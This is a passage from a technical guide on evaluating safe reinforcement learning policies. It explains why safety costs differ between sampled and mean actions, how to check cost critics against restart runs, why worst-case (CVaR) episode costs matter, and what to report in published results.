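| Vehicle in its lane, 1,000 steps | −76 | −29 |

The motor's earlier actions don't change its later decisions, so the difference in actions explains the whole gap. In the rut, the one-step total misses almost all of the gap, because sampled episodes contain few steps there. For the vehicle, the one-step total is too large, because each action is replaced by its mean while the others stay noisy. That noise often brings the vehicle close enough to the edge for one calmer step to prevent a violation. The mean policy keeps the vehicle at the centre, where adding or removing one noisy step makes hardly any difference.

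The third kind of run helps locate the problem. Sorting the stored states by V_mean(s) − V(s) would put the rut first, with a difference of 490. But sampled episodes may never reach the states where the mean policy fails, so the engineer should also store states from mean-policy episodes and restart from them with the noise on. If the cost drops, the noise was helping the robot escape.

Measuring a one-step effect at one state with an interval of ±0.5 takes about 77,000 independent runs of each kind if the standard deviation is 50. Using the same random numbers in both runs after the first step reduces the number of runs needed. Taking the mean action for 10 or 50 steps instead of one also reduces it, but the result then includes the effects of more than one step.

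A saved state must include everything that affects the rest of the episode: positions, velocities, the hazard layout, the step counter, the random generators and any memory inside the policy. To test this, the engineer can restart a sampled episode from the saved state with its original noise and check that it follows the original path.

### Compare the critic with measured cost

The engineer can also test the cost critic against the restart runs by discounting the measured costs the same way the critic does. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* used a similar check on two algorithms, CPO and a PID-Lagrangian method. It compared the critics' estimates for various states with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes of the current policy, and found that the critics consistently underestimated the cost during training across several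 environments.

That comparison measures the critic's error for the policy it was trained to evaluate. The engineer also needs the mean policy's cost from the same states. For the robot in the rut, the true discounted costs are about 9 with sampled actions and 99 with mean actions. If the critic returns 7, its estimate is 92 below the mean policy's cost. Only 2 of that is critic error, and the other 90 is the difference between the two policies' costs.

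If the critic takes an action as input, Q(s, μ(s)) should be compared with the second kind of restart run, which takes the mean action once and then samples the later actions. A high correlation between estimates and measurements doesn't show that the critic is accurate, because a critic that always returned half the true cost would correlate perfectly.

Time limits can make an accurate critic appear wrong. In Tetteh and Fleming's implementation, the critic's targets treat an episode that reaches its time limit as if it continued. Suppose a robot has a cost of 1 on every step and γ is 0.99. The critic should return 100 in every state, but a run started 100 steps before the time limit has a measured discounted cost of 63. Testing the critic at states with at least 500 steps left removes nearly all of this difference.

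### Why the average cost is not enough

Two policies can have the same average cost and still differ greatly in their worst episodes. Suppose the mean action lies inside a narrow hazard on all 100 steps in 16% of layouts, and just outside a wide hazard in the other 84%. In both cases, a sampled action has a 15.9% chance of causing a violation at each step. The sampled policy then has an average cost of about 16 in every layout, and its worst 10% of episodes average 22. The mean policy has a cost of 100 in 16% of layouts and zero in the rest. Its average is also 16, so the execution gap is nearly zero, but its worst 10% of episodes average 100.

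Tetteh and Fleming measured this kind of tail by running each trained policy for 100 episodes with mean actions and averaging the ten highest safety costs, a quantity called CVaR at the 10% level. In their main comparison, a method counts as safe on a task only if this average is at most 25 for every training seed.

The first tests covered five standard algorithms in nine pairings with three navigation tasks. None was safe, and the tail costs ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. CPO on PointGoal1 had an average cost of 19, which meets the usual constraint, but a tail cost of 139. OQ-SAC on PointPush1, another navigation task, had an average of 20 and a tail cost of 204. If the worst 10 of 100 episodes average 204, they contribute 20.4 to the overall mean, so practically all the cost came from the worst tenth. A policy with this pattern has a standard deviation of at least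 61 per episode, and measuring its gap to within ±10 could take nearly 290 episodes per arm.

Counting the episodes that stay within the limit can also mislead. In a variant of PointGoal1 with two hazards, 94 of 100 episodes had a cost of at most 25. But the tail cost was 116, so the other six episodes must have averaged at least 177.

Results were better on the velocity tasks. OQ-SAC was safe on every seed for HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper. On Walker2d its tail cost averaged 10.7 over five seeds, but one seed had 28.3, so it failed the criterion. PPO-Lagrangian on Hopper had an average tail cost of 18 and also failed on at least one seed. An average over seeds would have hidden both failures. But the criterion becomes stricter as seeds are added. A method with a 90% chance of passing on each seed has a 73% chance of passing on all three seeds, and only a 59% chance with five. Each tail estimate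 also uses only ten episodes, so 28.3 is not clearly above the limit.

Vignola and colleagues report both average and maximum violations for their simulated tasks. For one variant of their method on a cart-pole task, the maximum violation averaged 0.025 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.057. Violations can't be negative, so the standard deviation can be that large relative to the mean only if a single seed produced all the violations.

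Making the constraint stricter in training reduced the tail only in some tasks. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, SAC-Lagrangian produced safe tails when its training limit was 10 or 5 instead of 25, but Tetteh and Fleming tried this with one seed. On PointGoal1, none of the 17 tested settings had a safe tail, even as stricter constraints drove the return towards zero.

Tetteh and Fleming do not report the cost of the same policies with sampled actions, so none of this shows whether removing the noise caused the tails. In the highest-cost navigation episodes, violations accumulate over large parts of the episode instead of in one short burst. A robot trapped in a hazard would produce this pattern, but so would one that keeps driving through hazards on its way to the goal. Rerunning those layouts with sampled actions would help distinguish the two. In general, sorting the layouts by the paired difference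 in cost shows which episodes are worth inspecting.

### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Training log and sampled evaluation disagree | Older policies in the log, normaliser, episode length, discounting | Restore the training settings one at a time |
| Cost rises steadily as noise shrinks | Mean action in a hazard, or a choice that needs randomness | Look at individual episode costs |
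| Cost reaches a high plateau at low noise | Trap | Restart from mean-policy states with noise on |
| Cost falls as noise shrinks | Noise pushes a safe policy into a hazard | Compare the one-step total with the gap |
| Cost is lowest at intermediate noise | Opposite effects in different states | Sort stored states by V_mean(s) − V(s) |
| One-step total matches the gap | The actions themselves | Scale the noise in one component at a time |
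| Critic matches sampled cost only | Critic describes the sampled policy | Train a critic with mean actions in its targets |
| Critic matches neither cost | Estimation error, often from poor action coverage | Add mean-policy episodes to its data and retest |
| Averages agree, worst episodes differ | Cost concentrated in a few layouts | Rerun the worst layouts both ways |

### Without a resettable simulator

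An engineer cannot return a physical system to an exact earlier state, and even resetting it to the start may be laborious. Vignola and colleagues list the need for manual resets as a limitation of their method. Their race-car trial had 75 episodes for each of three seeds. If episode costs had a standard deviation of 50, splitting 75 episodes evenly between sampled and mean actions would give an interval of about ±23 for the difference in average cost.

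The comparison can still be fair if the experimenter randomizes the order of the two policies within small blocks of episodes. This keeps slow changes, such as a draining battery or worn tyres, from biasing the result. Neighbouring episodes with different policies then serve as approximate pairs.

The engineer can also lower the noise in stages and stop if the safety cost rises. In case A, the cost has already doubled when the noise is halved, before the mean policy runs. This precaution does not protect against a trap that appears only when the noise is almost gone.

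Random switching within an episode can partly replace the restart test. At random times, the controller takes mean actions for a block of, say, 50 steps, and the engineer compares the cost during and after these blocks with the cost in matching periods of sampling. Because the timing is random, both kinds of period start from similar states on average. The blocks reveal short-term effects but will miss a failure that takes hundreds of mean actions to develop.

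An engineer can also estimate the gap without new trials, either by estimating the mean policy's cost from existing logs, as far as the logged actions cover those the mean policy would take, or by running both policies in a learned model of the system. Vignola and colleagues use an ensemble of five such models on their car, and an engineer could compute the gap in each. If the five disagree about its sign, the data are not enough to determine it, but agreement would be weak evidence if all five were trained on the same sampled actions.

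### What to report

A reader can judge whether a published cost applies to the deployed policy if the report states:

- which action the policy took in evaluation: a sample, the mean, the squashed centre or the mode
- the noise level of each action component at the end of training, and any scaling of it in evaluation
- the number of evaluation episodes, their maximum length, and the seeds or starting states
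- the number of training seeds, with a result for each
- the sampled cost and the mean-policy cost of the same checkpoint, both undiscounted, with an interval for the difference
- the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes under both policies
- how the checkpoint was chosen, and whether the observation normaliser was frozen

A summary of the results might read: "We tested the final checkpoint with its normaliser frozen, using the same 200 layouts of 1,000 steps for both policies and a cost limit of 25. The cost was 23.8 with sampled actions at σ = 0.3 and 31.2 with mean actions, which is 7.4 higher (95% interval 3.1 to 11.7)." A full report would repeat this for each training seed and add the tail costs.

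Tetteh and Fleming already state the policy mode, number of episodes, evaluation seeds and use of undiscounted totals. Also reporting the sampled cost would require another 100 episodes per policy but no further training.
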